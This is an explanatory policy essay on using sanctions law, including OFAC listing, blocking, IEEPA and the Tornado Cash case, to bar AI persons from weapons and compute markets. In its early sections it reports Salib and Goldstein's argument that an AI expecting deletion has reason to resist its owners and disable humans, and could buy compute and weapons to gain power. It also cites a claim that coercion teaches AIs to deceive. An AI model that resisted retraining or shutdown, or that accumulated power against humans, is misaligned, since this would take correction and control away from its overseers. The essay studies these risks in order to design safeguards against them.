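# Economic sanctions as a model for barring AI persons from compute and weapons markets

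## What are AI persons, and what are economic sanctions?

An AI person would be an AI system, or a legal entity run by one, that the law allows to own property and make contracts in its own name. This status is a proposal and exists nowhere yet. It raises the question of what such a person should be forbidden to buy. The two obvious candidates are weapons and large amounts of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems. Governments already use economic sanctions to keep chosen parties out of chosen markets. The United States, for example, names a party, freezes its property, extends the freeze to companies it owns and threatens foreigners who deal with it. How well sanctions would work on AI persons is disputed, since nobody has tried them.

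### AI systems as property

Most legal systems divide entities into subjects, who hold rights and duties, and objects, which hold neither. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a subject to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a faulty machine or the owner of a dog. Similarly, when an AI agent orders chips today, the buyer is whoever it orders them for. At present, a rule against AIs buying chips could therefore bind only their owners.

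Alexander and colleagues divide legal subjects into human beings, whose personhood the law recognises, and companies, whose personhood the law creates and can abolish. Proposals to let AIs own things are mostly modelled on companies. They depend on what happens if an AI can sign a contract, not on whether it is conscious or can suffer.

### Why give an AI rights at all?

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) make the fullest case for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article. They argue that humans would be safer if capable AIs had the private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm.

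The argument starts from ownership. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent, and a replacement's would overlap by eighty. The owner does best to retrain or delete the first AI, and the law supports the owner. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist. Because police and governments would side with the owner, it also has a reason to disable humans in general, not just its owner.

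Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and AIs as a game in which each side chooses to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking therefore raises a side's share from 3,000 to 5,000 if the other holds back, and from nothing to 1,000 if the other attacks. Since each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, both attack, and together they end up with 2,000 when they could have had 6,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

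Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing further to lose. They argue that a right not to be deleted does not help on its own either. Humans lose roughly as much from such a right as the AI gains, so the AI has good reason to doubt that they will keep honouring it.

Contracts change the payoffs from cooperating and cheating. Without courts, an ordinary sale is a small prisoner's dilemma. Whoever performs second does better by keeping both the goods and the money, so nobody trades. If a court will make the cheater pay, keeping the bargain becomes the better choice for both sides. Humans and AIs could not make a credible peace treaty this way, because no court would remain to enforce it after a breach. But they could make repeated small deals. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some hours of compute to use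 as it likes. Each deal leaves both sides a little richer, and in the model the expected value of future deals grows until it exceeds what either side could seize in one attack.

That is a claim about incentives in a model whose numbers Salib and Goldstein chose. They acknowledge that other games, such as chicken, might describe the starting position better. They also acknowledge that even with rights in place, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because attacking first is still rational if either side expects an attack. A ban on sales raises a different problem. The model treats humanity as a single player, so it can't represent a market with many sellers, one of whom may gain from a sale that leaves everyone else worse off.

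Sekatskaya (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. *Against Coercion* argues that control by threat teaches AIs to deceive and that a mutually beneficial "Synthetic Social Contract" would be more stable.

### What an AI might do with the money

Rights would let an AI grow rich, and Salib and Goldstein concede that this could go badly. The AI could spend its earnings on data and computing power to make itself more capable, or on weapons or political influence.

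They illustrate why this matters with a small calculation. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, war is worth 40 percent of the total to each side, and both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 percent. The same arithmetic applies to an AI whose purchases have raised its chance of victory to 90 percent. War is then worth 72 percent of the total to the AI and 8 percent to humans, so a peaceful bargain is still possible, but it would leave humans with between 8 and 28 percent. If the AI could also win without destroying anything, no peaceful split would be better than war for both sides. By this reasoning, the worst purchase an AI person could make is a weapon that harms people and leaves everything else intact.

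Salib and Goldstein think this worry applies only to AIs of intermediate strength. Such an AI would be strong enough to threaten humans, able to use its rights to gain more power, and able to gain so much that it no longer feared a conflict or needed human trading partners. A weaker system would stay controllable whether or not it had rights, and an overwhelmingly strong one would not need rights to win a conflict. They propose attaching duties to the rights. One duty would forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. Another would forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence. To support these duties, AIs would have to disclose information to regulators, log what they use compute for, and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or access to certain transactions, much as a lawyer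 can lose a licence for misconduct.

Compute is not among the forbidden purchases, which makes sense because most of the bargains the scheme imagines consist of humans giving AIs compute in return for something. Humans own the computers, and AIs need them for whatever they want to do, so a complete ban would remove much of the AI's reason to keep the peace. The scheme could tolerate a ceiling on quantity or a limit on use, but either is harder to police than a flat prohibition. A seller can refuse to sell missiles to an AI person without knowing anything else about it, but to enforce a ceiling on chips, the seller would have to know how many the buyer already had.

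### How close any law has come

Argentina has gone furthest. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. As Stanciuc explained in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), the bill would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and it would not need any human shareholders.

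The draft introduces two new forms. The first is the "automated company". *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) quotes its definition as a company that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It would have to declare this in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The second form is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose rules run as software on a shared digital ledger. The DAO is the more autonomous of the two, but according to Stanciuc, it would still need a human legal representative to act wherever the law demands a person's signature, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

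That did not satisfy the critics. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists the objections raised in a Senate committee in June, which concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced concessions under which someone must always answer for an automated company. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), this rules out a company with no human involvement. Bullrich spoke of physical persons bearing responsibility, but also said that the managing body would need at least one *legal* person fit to supervise the automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. If that version survives, the human may be involved less directly than the headlines suggest, through a second company.

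Beraza reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026) that Argentina's governing bloc was still negotiating changes to the bill in exchange for votes at the end of August. On 2 October 2026, Abel described the bill as still in committee. Another proposal, the A-corp, is a company that humans would own and AIs would run.

By contrast, some American states have acted against AI personhood. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a "person" in 2023. These statutes also cover animals and features of the natural environment, so they look at least as much like a reaction to lawsuits on behalf of rivers as a considered policy on AI. They deny personhood only to the AI system itself. A company is already a legal person, and it does not obviously stop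 being one because software makes its decisions.

### Sanctions: who imposes them, and on whom

Economic sanctions are restrictions that governments place on trade, finance or travel involving a chosen party, usually a foreign one, for security or foreign policy reasons. The United Nations Security Council can impose them on behalf of all member states. The European Union and individual countries impose their own, and the United States imposes the most. Most American programmes rest on emergency powers that Congress gave the president in a 1977 statute. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers most of them.

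Some sanctions cover a whole country. The American embargo on Cuba, in place since the early 1960s, forbids nearly all trade with the island, whoever the buyer is. Other sanctions apply only to those named on a list. OFAC publishes the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List), which names people, companies, ships and aircraft. Americans must freeze their property and may not deal with them. The Commerce Department keeps a narrower list, the Entity List, of foreign parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods, including certain chips, without a licence. A firm on the Entity List can still hold a dollar bank account.

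Sanctions lists became more common after the 1990s, when the UN embargo on Iraq did great harm to ordinary Iraqis and governments looked for ways to target the people responsible and spare the rest. Lists make more work for sellers, who must find out who their customers are.

A ban on AI persons would only partly resemble either an embargo or list-based sanctions. Like an embargo, it would cover a whole class, but the class has no territory, ports or passports. Sellers would have to identify each buyer, as they do under list-based sanctions, but possibly without a list.

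### Coercing, constraining and signalling

In *Coercing, Constraining and Signalling* (2011), the political scientist Francesco Giumelli distinguished three purposes of sanctions. Coercive sanctions are meant to change the target's behaviour by making it lose too much if it continues. Constraining sanctions are meant to make the target less able to continue, whatever it decides. Signalling sanctions are used to show the target, or an audience at home or abroad, that some conduct is unacceptable. One measure often serves several purposes, and it can fail at one while working fairly well for another. Sanctions have not persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but they may have made the weapons slower and more expensive to build.

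Barring AI persons from the markets for arms and compute is meant to constrain them. Most of the penalties Salib and Goldstein have in mind work instead by deterrence, where the AI obeys because it has wealth and future trade to lose. A constraining ban threatens the seller, such as a chip distributor or arms dealer, with a fine. It can therefore work even on an AI that has stopped caring about its own losses, which is the AI one would most want to stop. But the ban depends on sellers being able to recognise the buyer and having reason to refuse.

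No country has enacted a sanctions-style exclusion of AI persons. The nearest proposal is Salib and Goldstein's set of duties, which they describe in terms of company regulation and professional licensing, not sanctions. Under their proposal, an AI loses access to a market if it breaks a rule, whereas a party designated under sanctions loses access from the day it is listed, even if no court has convicted it.

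Sanctions meant to constrain AI persons should be judged by how much less compute or weaponry an AI person obtains than it would without the ban, how much later it obtains it, and at what cost. The length of the sanctions list and the size of the fines are poor guides. Partial success usually counts for something, since a weapons programme that takes ten years instead of five has been constrained. It might count for less with AI persons. If the danger begins once an AI has enough compute to stop fearing a conflict, a ban that only raises the price of chips delays the danger, and its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

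## Can an AI be named on a sanctions list?

OFAC has put people, companies, ships and, in one case, a piece of software on the SDN List. It could probably list a foreign company run by an AI today, because the list already covers companies, whoever runs them. An AI system with no legal form would be harder to list. An AI-run company whose owners, property and activities were all American would also be harder to list, because the law behind most US sanctions requires a link to a foreign party.

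### How a party gets onto the list

Designation, the official naming of a sanctions target, begins with the president. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most American sanctions programmes, the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat and issues an order stating which conduct or connections qualify a party for blocking. Blocking freezes a party's property and forbids all unlicensed dealings in it, but the party keeps title. Treasury officials decide who meets the order's criteria. For example, a 2015 order on cyberattacks covers those who carry out certain attacks from abroad and anyone who has "materially assisted" them. An AI could do either, but the regulations of OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, apply to persons, meaning individuals and entities. They define entities as partnerships, trusts, corporations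 and other organisations. An AI system on its own probably doesn't fit that definition, though a company run by one does.

OFAC's staff next compile a file of evidence, which may include news reports, company records and classified intelligence. They do not have to prove a crime. If the party sues, judges ask whether OFAC had reason to believe that the party met the criteria, and they defer heavily to the agency. OFAC usually doesn't warn the party before listing it, because a warning would give it time to move its money. A case against an AI might be unusually well documented if its operator kept logs, but OFAC would still have to show which AI had acted.

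OFAC then publishes the name with details that help others recognise the party. These details can vary widely (OFAC, 2025). For Roman Semenov, a founder of the software service Tornado Cash, OFAC listed aliases, a birth date, a nationality, a passport number, email addresses and cryptocurrency addresses. For Tornado Cash itself, it listed a website, a founding year and dozens of cryptocurrency addresses. Most of an AI's identifiers would be closer to a cryptocurrency address, which anyone can create in seconds, than to a birth date, which lasts for life.

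Banks and sellers enforce the list day to day. Their software compares customers and payments with the list, allowing for misspellings, and an employee checks possible matches against other details in the listing. If a match is real, a bank must freeze the property and report it to OFAC within ten business days. A firm can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know whom it was dealing with, so firms tend to be cautious. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after the credit bureau TransUnion flagged him as a possible match. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez's case covered 8,185 people by the time it reached the Supreme Court in 2021. Screening AIs by name could cause errors on a larger scale, because if OFAC listed an AI under the name of its model, sellers would have reason to suspect every customer using that model.

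A listed party can petition OFAC for removal. It can argue that the evidence was too weak or that circumstances have changed, and it can propose remedies, such as the resignation of a director. OFAC has no deadline for deciding. U.S. Treasury (2022) describes the ultimate goal of sanctions as "a positive change in behavior", not punishment. An AI could offer to be retrained, which a human cannot do. OFAC would then have to decide whether retraining had reformed the listed AI or replaced it with another one, and whether every copy had been retrained.

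### The Tornado Cash case

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs on Ethereum, a public ledger on which anyone can see every payment between addresses. Users deposit a fixed sum, such as one ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If a thousand people have each deposited one ETH, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose money a given withdrawal is. The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that carry out transactions automatically. By 2020 nobody controlled the main pools. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a ceremony that, according to a ruling quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), "irrevocably" removed the option for anyone to update, remove or control the code.

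OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022. According to the U.S. Treasury, criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The Treasury said that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls, although by then no one could add any to the immutable pools. In November 2022 OFAC listed it again, this time naming 53 addresses linked to its smart contracts.

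Six Tornado Cash users sued with money from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. In August 2023 a district judge in Texas sided with the Treasury and likened the smart contracts to vending machines, which make binding offers with no shopkeeper present. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the court rejected the analogy because a vending machine, unlike the smart contracts, has an owner.

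*Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) sets out the court's reasoning. IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Property is something a person can own, and an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money after the listing. OFAC pointed to its own broader definition of property, which includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The judges replied that a contract needs two parties, and here one side was only code, while a service requires human effort. They accepted that the government had good reason to go after money launderers but left it to Congress to fill the gap in the law.

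The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralised finance, the Treasury then tried to save part of the designation by asking for a judgment confined to the immutable contracts, or else for time to remove the listing itself. On 21 March 2025 OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list but left Semenov on it. The official explanation for the delisting, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, was a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" involved.

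The Tornado Cash listing lasted 31 months, and it had an effect even though no one could switch off the software. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, tracked the pools through December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Tokens that let holders vote on how Tornado Cash is run lost about 60 percent of their market value within days. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges refused transactions involving the listed addresses.

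Tornado Cash transactions stayed low, but after a wave of withdrawals, balances in all but the largest-denomination pool rose above their earlier average. A fuller pool hides its users better, so Tornado Cash still worked for people determined to use it. Fewer new addresses were joining, however, so users had somewhat less privacy than one would expect from the balances.

Brownworth and colleagues also studied builders, the specialised firms that assemble transactions into blocks for Ethereum's ledger. Twelve builders produced about 79 percent of the blocks, and together they could have made Tornado Cash nearly unusable by refusing its transactions. But the share of blocks containing such transactions generally rose. After the August 2023 ruling for the Treasury, some large builders began excluding them, and two others then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still included them.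 Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees on average, so fees do not seem to explain why some builders kept accepting them. The researchers could not see anyone's nationality, and many foreigners could legally keep using the service, so these figures measure cooperation with the sanctions rather than compliance with the law.

Most of the fall in use probably came from businesses with names, bank accounts and lawyers, which ordinary users relied on to reach the code. A ban on selling compute to AI persons would rely on similar businesses. It would have one advantage over the Tornado Cash sanctions, because a data centre has an owner who can turn a customer away. The builders' behaviour suggests that some sellers would not apply the ban until they knew it was lawful.

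### What changes when the software can own property

The main argument in *Van Loon* would not protect an AI person. An AI person could by definition own things, so OFAC could block its bank balance, chips and data centre lease as property. It could also accept or reject an offer, so its agreements would be contracts even on the Fifth Circuit's strict reading.

The ruling still leaves gaps. If a service requires human effort, the work an AI person sells is arguably not a service, and a ban on buying services from it would not cover that work. OFAC could probably solve this by treating the agreement to do the work as a contract. Published model weights are a harder case because once anyone can download them, no one can stop others from running them, which is roughly what the court held about the pools. A copyright holder might still have formal rights in the weights, but freezing an AI person's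 bank account would not affect copies of its weights on other people's computers.

Control matters as well as ownership. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation requires decentralised organisations' code to be amendable, and that this may bring the code back within OFAC's reach. Similarly, an AI person whose owner could retrain it or shut it down would be much easier to sanction than one nobody could alter.

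### Why a domestic AI person would need a new law

The president can use IEEPA only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and can block only property in which a foreign party has an interest. Suppose an AI person registered in Delaware, owned by an American and running on servers in Virginia, began to stockpile chips. Even if this posed a serious threat, the president could not use IEEPA, because neither the threat nor any interest in the property would be foreign.

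Courts have interpreted "interest" fairly broadly. OFAC froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, after the attacks of September 2001. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that IEEPA could apply to an American corporation if foreigners had a beneficial interest in its property. IEEPA might therefore apply to an AI person with a foreign investor. But the size of an AI person's stockpile has nothing to do with where its investors live, and the president would still have to identify a threat from abroad.

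IEEPA also exempts "informational materials". The president may not use the act to regulate their import or export, whatever the format, and Congress's examples range from films to news feeds. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to stop the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok, and in 2024 Congress passed a separate law to deal with the app. Chips and missiles are not informational materials, but model weights and weapon designs might be, which seems to be untested in court. OFAC reads the exemption as leaving out works that are unfinished when the deal is made, so the exemption would not protect a design that an AI drew up to order. Congress also excluded some export-controlled items. Even so, sanctions under IEEPA might keep an AI person from buying foreign chips while leaving it free to buy foreign weights that would let it do more with the chips it had.

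A domestic ban would therefore need its own statute. Congress could base it on its power to regulate interstate commerce, which requires no foreign emergency or foreign interest. Congress would have to specify whether the ban covered AI systems with no corporate form, rented compute as well as purchased chips, and the transfer of weights. Leaving these points to OFAC would be risky. The Fifth Circuit did not defer to the agency's reading of "property", because the Supreme Court had ruled a few months earlier that judges must determine the best reading of a statute themselves.

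### Thin and thick identity

Even under a well-drafted statute, a seller would be unsure which AI it was dealing with. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Months later, FBI agents arrive because someone's software has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, no one recognises the agent that approved the connection, and it is hard to say even how many AIs were involved.

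Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that could matter to the law. Thin identity links an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, much as know-your-customer rules link a bank account to its holder. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose behaviour it is meant to change.

A thought experiment about twins explains thick identity. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both twins are content as long as either one prospers, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does and give Betty her assets before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. It is often unclear which case applies to AI copies. A copy may be as pleased by another's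 success as by its own, or may care only about what it achieves itself.

If OFAC lists one copy of an AI and another copy keeps buying compute or weapons, the listing has missed part of its target. If OFAC lists every copy, it also blocks copies with different users, memories and aims. An AI may also receive new weights, instructions and memories until little remains of the system that OFAC listed. People who change their names to avoid sanctions still have the same faces and birth dates, but a renamed copy of an AI might share no published identifier with the original, which makes evasion easier.

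### Keys, registries and permits

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company owned by humans and managed by an AI. The owners would have to disclose their identities, and the AI would hold a secret digital key. The company's acts would be legally valid only if they carried a certificate made with that key. The AI could also issue limited permits to other AIs, for example to spend up to $100 on the company's behalf. Before making a deal, a seller would check the certificate against a public registry, which would take a fraction of a second. The seller would not need to know whether it had dealt with the same AI the day before.

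This solves the problem of thin identity, at least in theory. The argument for thick identity is more speculative. An A-corp would hold the money and compute its AIs needed, so its manager would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and die out. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable aims, so the law could then reward and punish them.

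That may be a reasonable prediction about how companies would organise themselves internally, but it does not guarantee that each AI would have only one company. Copies with identical goals could run two A-corps under different owners, and if OFAC blocked the first, the second would have a clean record. Arbel and colleagues think that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage AIs from creating A-corps in bulk. Such costs might deter an AI that wanted a new company for every task, but probably not one that wanted enough chips to fill a data centre.

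For a ban on particular goods, the registry may be the most useful part of the proposal. It could record each A-corp's identity and permissions, so that an A-corp could trade in some markets but not others. A purchase outside those permissions would fail, as a card payment does above the credit limit. Legislators could deny every A-corp permission to buy missiles and limit how much compute each could buy.

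Registration does not depend on legal personhood. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers for AI agents, from a simple identifier to a bond that guarantees payment if something goes wrong. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She would borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars, so that officials could always find someone responsible and suspend the activity. A chip seller needs a credential it can check, and could work with any of these systems. Argentina's bill for automated companies does not supply such a credential, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The label in the company's name would show a seller that AIs ran it, but the bill has no registry of keys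 and does not require the company to disclose its owners.

### Listing some AIs or barring all of them

A sanctions list leaves everyone free to buy except those named on it. A ban by status excludes all AI persons by default, so each buyer has to show that it is human or has a permit. Shops already sell alcohol this way, asking young-looking customers for proof of age rather than keeping a list of children.

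A sanctions list would miss any AI that officials have not yet noticed, including a copy made that morning. A ban by status would block the new copy because it would have no permit, but it would also block people and companies that could not prove what they were. Requiring that proof might be acceptable for missiles, since buyers need government approval anyway, and for large orders of advanced chips. It would be a greater burden for the many small customers who rent compute by the hour.

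Under the A-corp proposal, AI agents would have to show credentials, while people buying for themselves would face no new checks. This may be enough for ordinary commerce, where an agent without credentials would have trouble getting anyone to honour a contract. It would not be enough to enforce a ban, because an AI that hid its credentials would look like a human customer. Sellers would have to ask every customer for proof that they are human. Even then, a person with a real passport could be buying on an AI's behalf.

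Barring AI persons by status and then issuing permits seems the better starting point, at least for weapons and large amounts of compute. If an AI person misbehaved, officials could revoke its permit and put the humans and companies that bought for it on a sanctions list.

### What process would an excluded AI be owed?

The leading warning about unfair listings is the case of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, an American charity that was part of a larger organisation based in Saudi Arabia. OFAC froze the charity's assets in February 2004 and designated it as a supporter of terrorism that September. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury*, the federal appeals court for the western states found the evidence sufficient and allowed OFAC to rely on secret intelligence. But OFAC had told the charity only one of its three reasons. The court held that this violated due process, the constitutional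 guarantee of fair procedure, and that OFAC should have tried to provide an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with security clearance see the evidence. It also held that OFAC needed a warrant to freeze a domestic organisation's assets. The charity still stayed on the list, because the court concluded that better notice would not have changed the result.

Al Haramain was a corporation, so an American company run by an AI could presumably make the same arguments. Some would be harder for OFAC to answer. If officials explained how they had recognised a particular AI, they might teach others how to avoid being recognised. There might also be no one to notify if the AI that made the purchases had shut down. And an AI needs compute to run, so a freeze that cut off its compute would leave it unable to contest the freeze, whereas a person with a frozen bank account can still talk to a lawyer.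 A fair procedure would need to leave the AI enough compute to answer the case against it, or appoint a human to do so.

The objection to a ban by status is that an AI person would lose access to a market without having done anything wrong. Whatever its moral force, this objection may be weak in an American court. In 2003 the Supreme Court considered a Connecticut law that put convicted sex offenders on a public register. It held that they had no right to a hearing on whether they were still dangerous, because the law applied to them either way. By the same reasoning, an AI person could demand a hearing on whether it was an AI but not on whether it was harmless. Humans whom a seller mistook for machines might have the strongest complaints.

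The answer could also depend on what kind of person the law considers an AI to be. A government can dissolve a company, but it cannot withdraw the basic rights of a natural person, such as a human. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even an AI with the rights of a natural person could lawfully be switched off for safety, provided that its weights and state were saved and officials regularly reviewed the decision. They compare this to quarantine and pretrial detention. Exclusion from the arms and compute markets is usually milder than being switched off, so it should be easier to justify on the same terms. A permanent ban with no way to apply for a permit would not meet those terms, because it would not provide regular review.

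## What does blocking take away, and should an AI person lose all of it?

A blocked party still owns its property but can do almost nothing with it. A blocked AI person could not pay for the compute it runs on. If a government blocked every AI person, it would cancel the private-law rights it had granted them, so full blocking makes sense only as a penalty for particular AI persons. A ban on only weapons and large amounts of compute would let AI persons keep the rest of their trade, but they would still have money to pay someone else to buy the banned goods for them.

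### The day of blocking

Blocking takes effect as soon as OFAC lists a party. It differs from seizure because, as OFAC explains, the blocked person keeps title to its property but loses "the exercise of powers and privileges normally associated with ownership", which in practice is nearly everything. The blocked person can't sell its house or withdraw ten dollars, and Americans can't work for it, sell to it or buy from it.

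Suppose an AI person registered abroad has $2 million in an American bank. It rents servers in a Virginia data centre for $50,000 a month and earns $80,000 a month by checking invoices for an American hospital. OFAC then adds it to its sanctions list.

The bank must stop all withdrawals and hold the money in an interest-bearing account, from which it may deduct its normal charges. It reports the freeze to OFAC and then reports the property every year, giving its value on 30 June, calculated as OFAC instructs. Banks may pool frozen money from several parties if their records would let them release each party's money with the interest OFAC requires.

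The data centre must stop serving the AI person and cannot accept next month's rent. If the AI person runs on those servers, it stops running. The data centre should probably keep its stored files, since the AI person may own them and deleting them could count as an unlicensed dealing. Blocking might therefore pause an AI person without destroying it. If the AI person owned chips stored in the building, it would still owe storage fees but could not pay them from its frozen money. OFAC could sell the chips and freeze the proceeds.

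The hospital must stop sending invoices and stop accepting the AI person's work. Any money it owes for work already done goes into a blocked account. The hospital has done nothing wrong, but it needs a new supplier by the afternoon. The AI person is still worth more than $2 million but cannot spend any of it.

The usual way out of blocking is a licence. A general licence is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. OFAC often issues one when it lists a large company, to give customers some weeks to wind down their contracts. A specific licence covers one applicant's transactions and can take months to obtain. Without a licence, a blocked party cannot unblock its property by transferring it to someone else. Under OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), property within US jurisdiction stays blocked until OFAC authorises a dealing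 or takes the owner off the list. The main exception is for mistakes, so a bank that has frozen the wrong customer's account can release the money itself and report the error to OFAC.

Human targets can often get permission to pay for necessities. Since 2002, the UN Security Council has let governments release frozen money to people on its terrorism list for food, rent and medicine. The nearest equivalent for an AI person would be compute. Unlike groceries, though, compute can make its recipient more capable and therefore more dangerous. A licence for an AI's basic expenses would therefore need to limit how much compute it could buy and how it could use it. The licence might allow enough compute to keep one copy running and in touch with its lawyer, but none for training.

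### Liability without fault

OFAC can fine firms that did not know whom they were serving. This is a form of strict liability, or liability without fault. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, was about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. Criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, apply only to people who break the law wilfully.

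OFAC rarely seeks anything near the maximum penalty from a careless firm. In 2020 Amazon paid $134,523, when the maximum was more than $1 billion, for selling to customers in sanctioned places and to some listed people. Its screening software had missed entries such as "Krimea". OFAC is much harsher on firms that knowingly violate sanctions. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, almost $216 million. GVA had knowingly managed an investment for a blocked Russian oligarch through his nephew, according to OFAC, and had failed to comply with a subpoena.

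If the same rules applied to AI persons, a data centre that unknowingly sold $40 of computing time to a blocked one could in theory owe more than 9,000 times the price of the sale. OFAC would probably demand far less, but a cautious seller might still turn away every customer that looked like an AI, which would make the ban stricter than legislators intended. Congress could protect sellers who had checked a buyer's certificate against a public registry. Sellers would still have a reason to check buyers, but less reason to refuse every customer that might be an AI.

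### What a listing costs its target

Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, estimated how much damage listing does, using the sanctions that the United States and the European Union imposed from 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. They identified 584 companies that were on a list or had ties to a listed businessperson, and found 545 of them in a commercial database. They compared these companies and their subsidiaries with about 78,000 others in the same countries and industries, using data for 2012 to 2016. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of sanctions with that of the collapse in the price of oil, Russia's main export, during this period.

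On average, a sanctioned company lost about a quarter of its revenue, half of its assets and a third of its staff relative to similar companies. Its chance of going out of business rose by about three percentage points. Less than 1 percent of the similar companies closed each year.

These figures measure the gap between sanctioned companies and their peers. That gap is larger than the absolute loss if customers moved from a sanctioned company to an unsanctioned rival, and smaller if foreign banks avoided the whole industry.

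Companies that the Russian government considered strategic fared better. Their revenue did not fall measurably compared with their peers', and they lost about half as much of their assets as other sanctioned companies. Government help probably explains much of this. In April 2014, for example, the state gave the sanctioned Bank Rossiya the sole contract to service Russia's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. The total cost of protecting such companies is uncertain. Ahn and Ludema estimated that making up for lost revenue cost the government at least $13 billion. In a later presentation of the research, Ahn (2022) put the total cost of protection at about $77 billion.

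An AI person would have no treasury to support it unless a government or a large company depended on its work. Renting its compute would also make it vulnerable. Ahn found that sanctions did much more damage in industries that relied on Western services such as finance and technology, probably because substitutes were hard to find. The AI person would rely on one such service for everything it did.

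### How often do governments give in?

A company can lose half its assets without its government changing its policy. Russia kept Crimea, and Ahn and Ludema did not test whether sanctions can change a government's policy. In the best-known attempt to do so, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 and judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of them. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, and about 30 percent of the time when it was more ambitious.

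In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) had already re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of the 40. Force, used directly or indirectly, had settled 18 of the others. In eight there was no evidence that the target had made the concession demanded, six were not economic sanctions by Pape's definition, and three were unclear. These corrections would reduce the success rate from about 34 percent to 4 percent.

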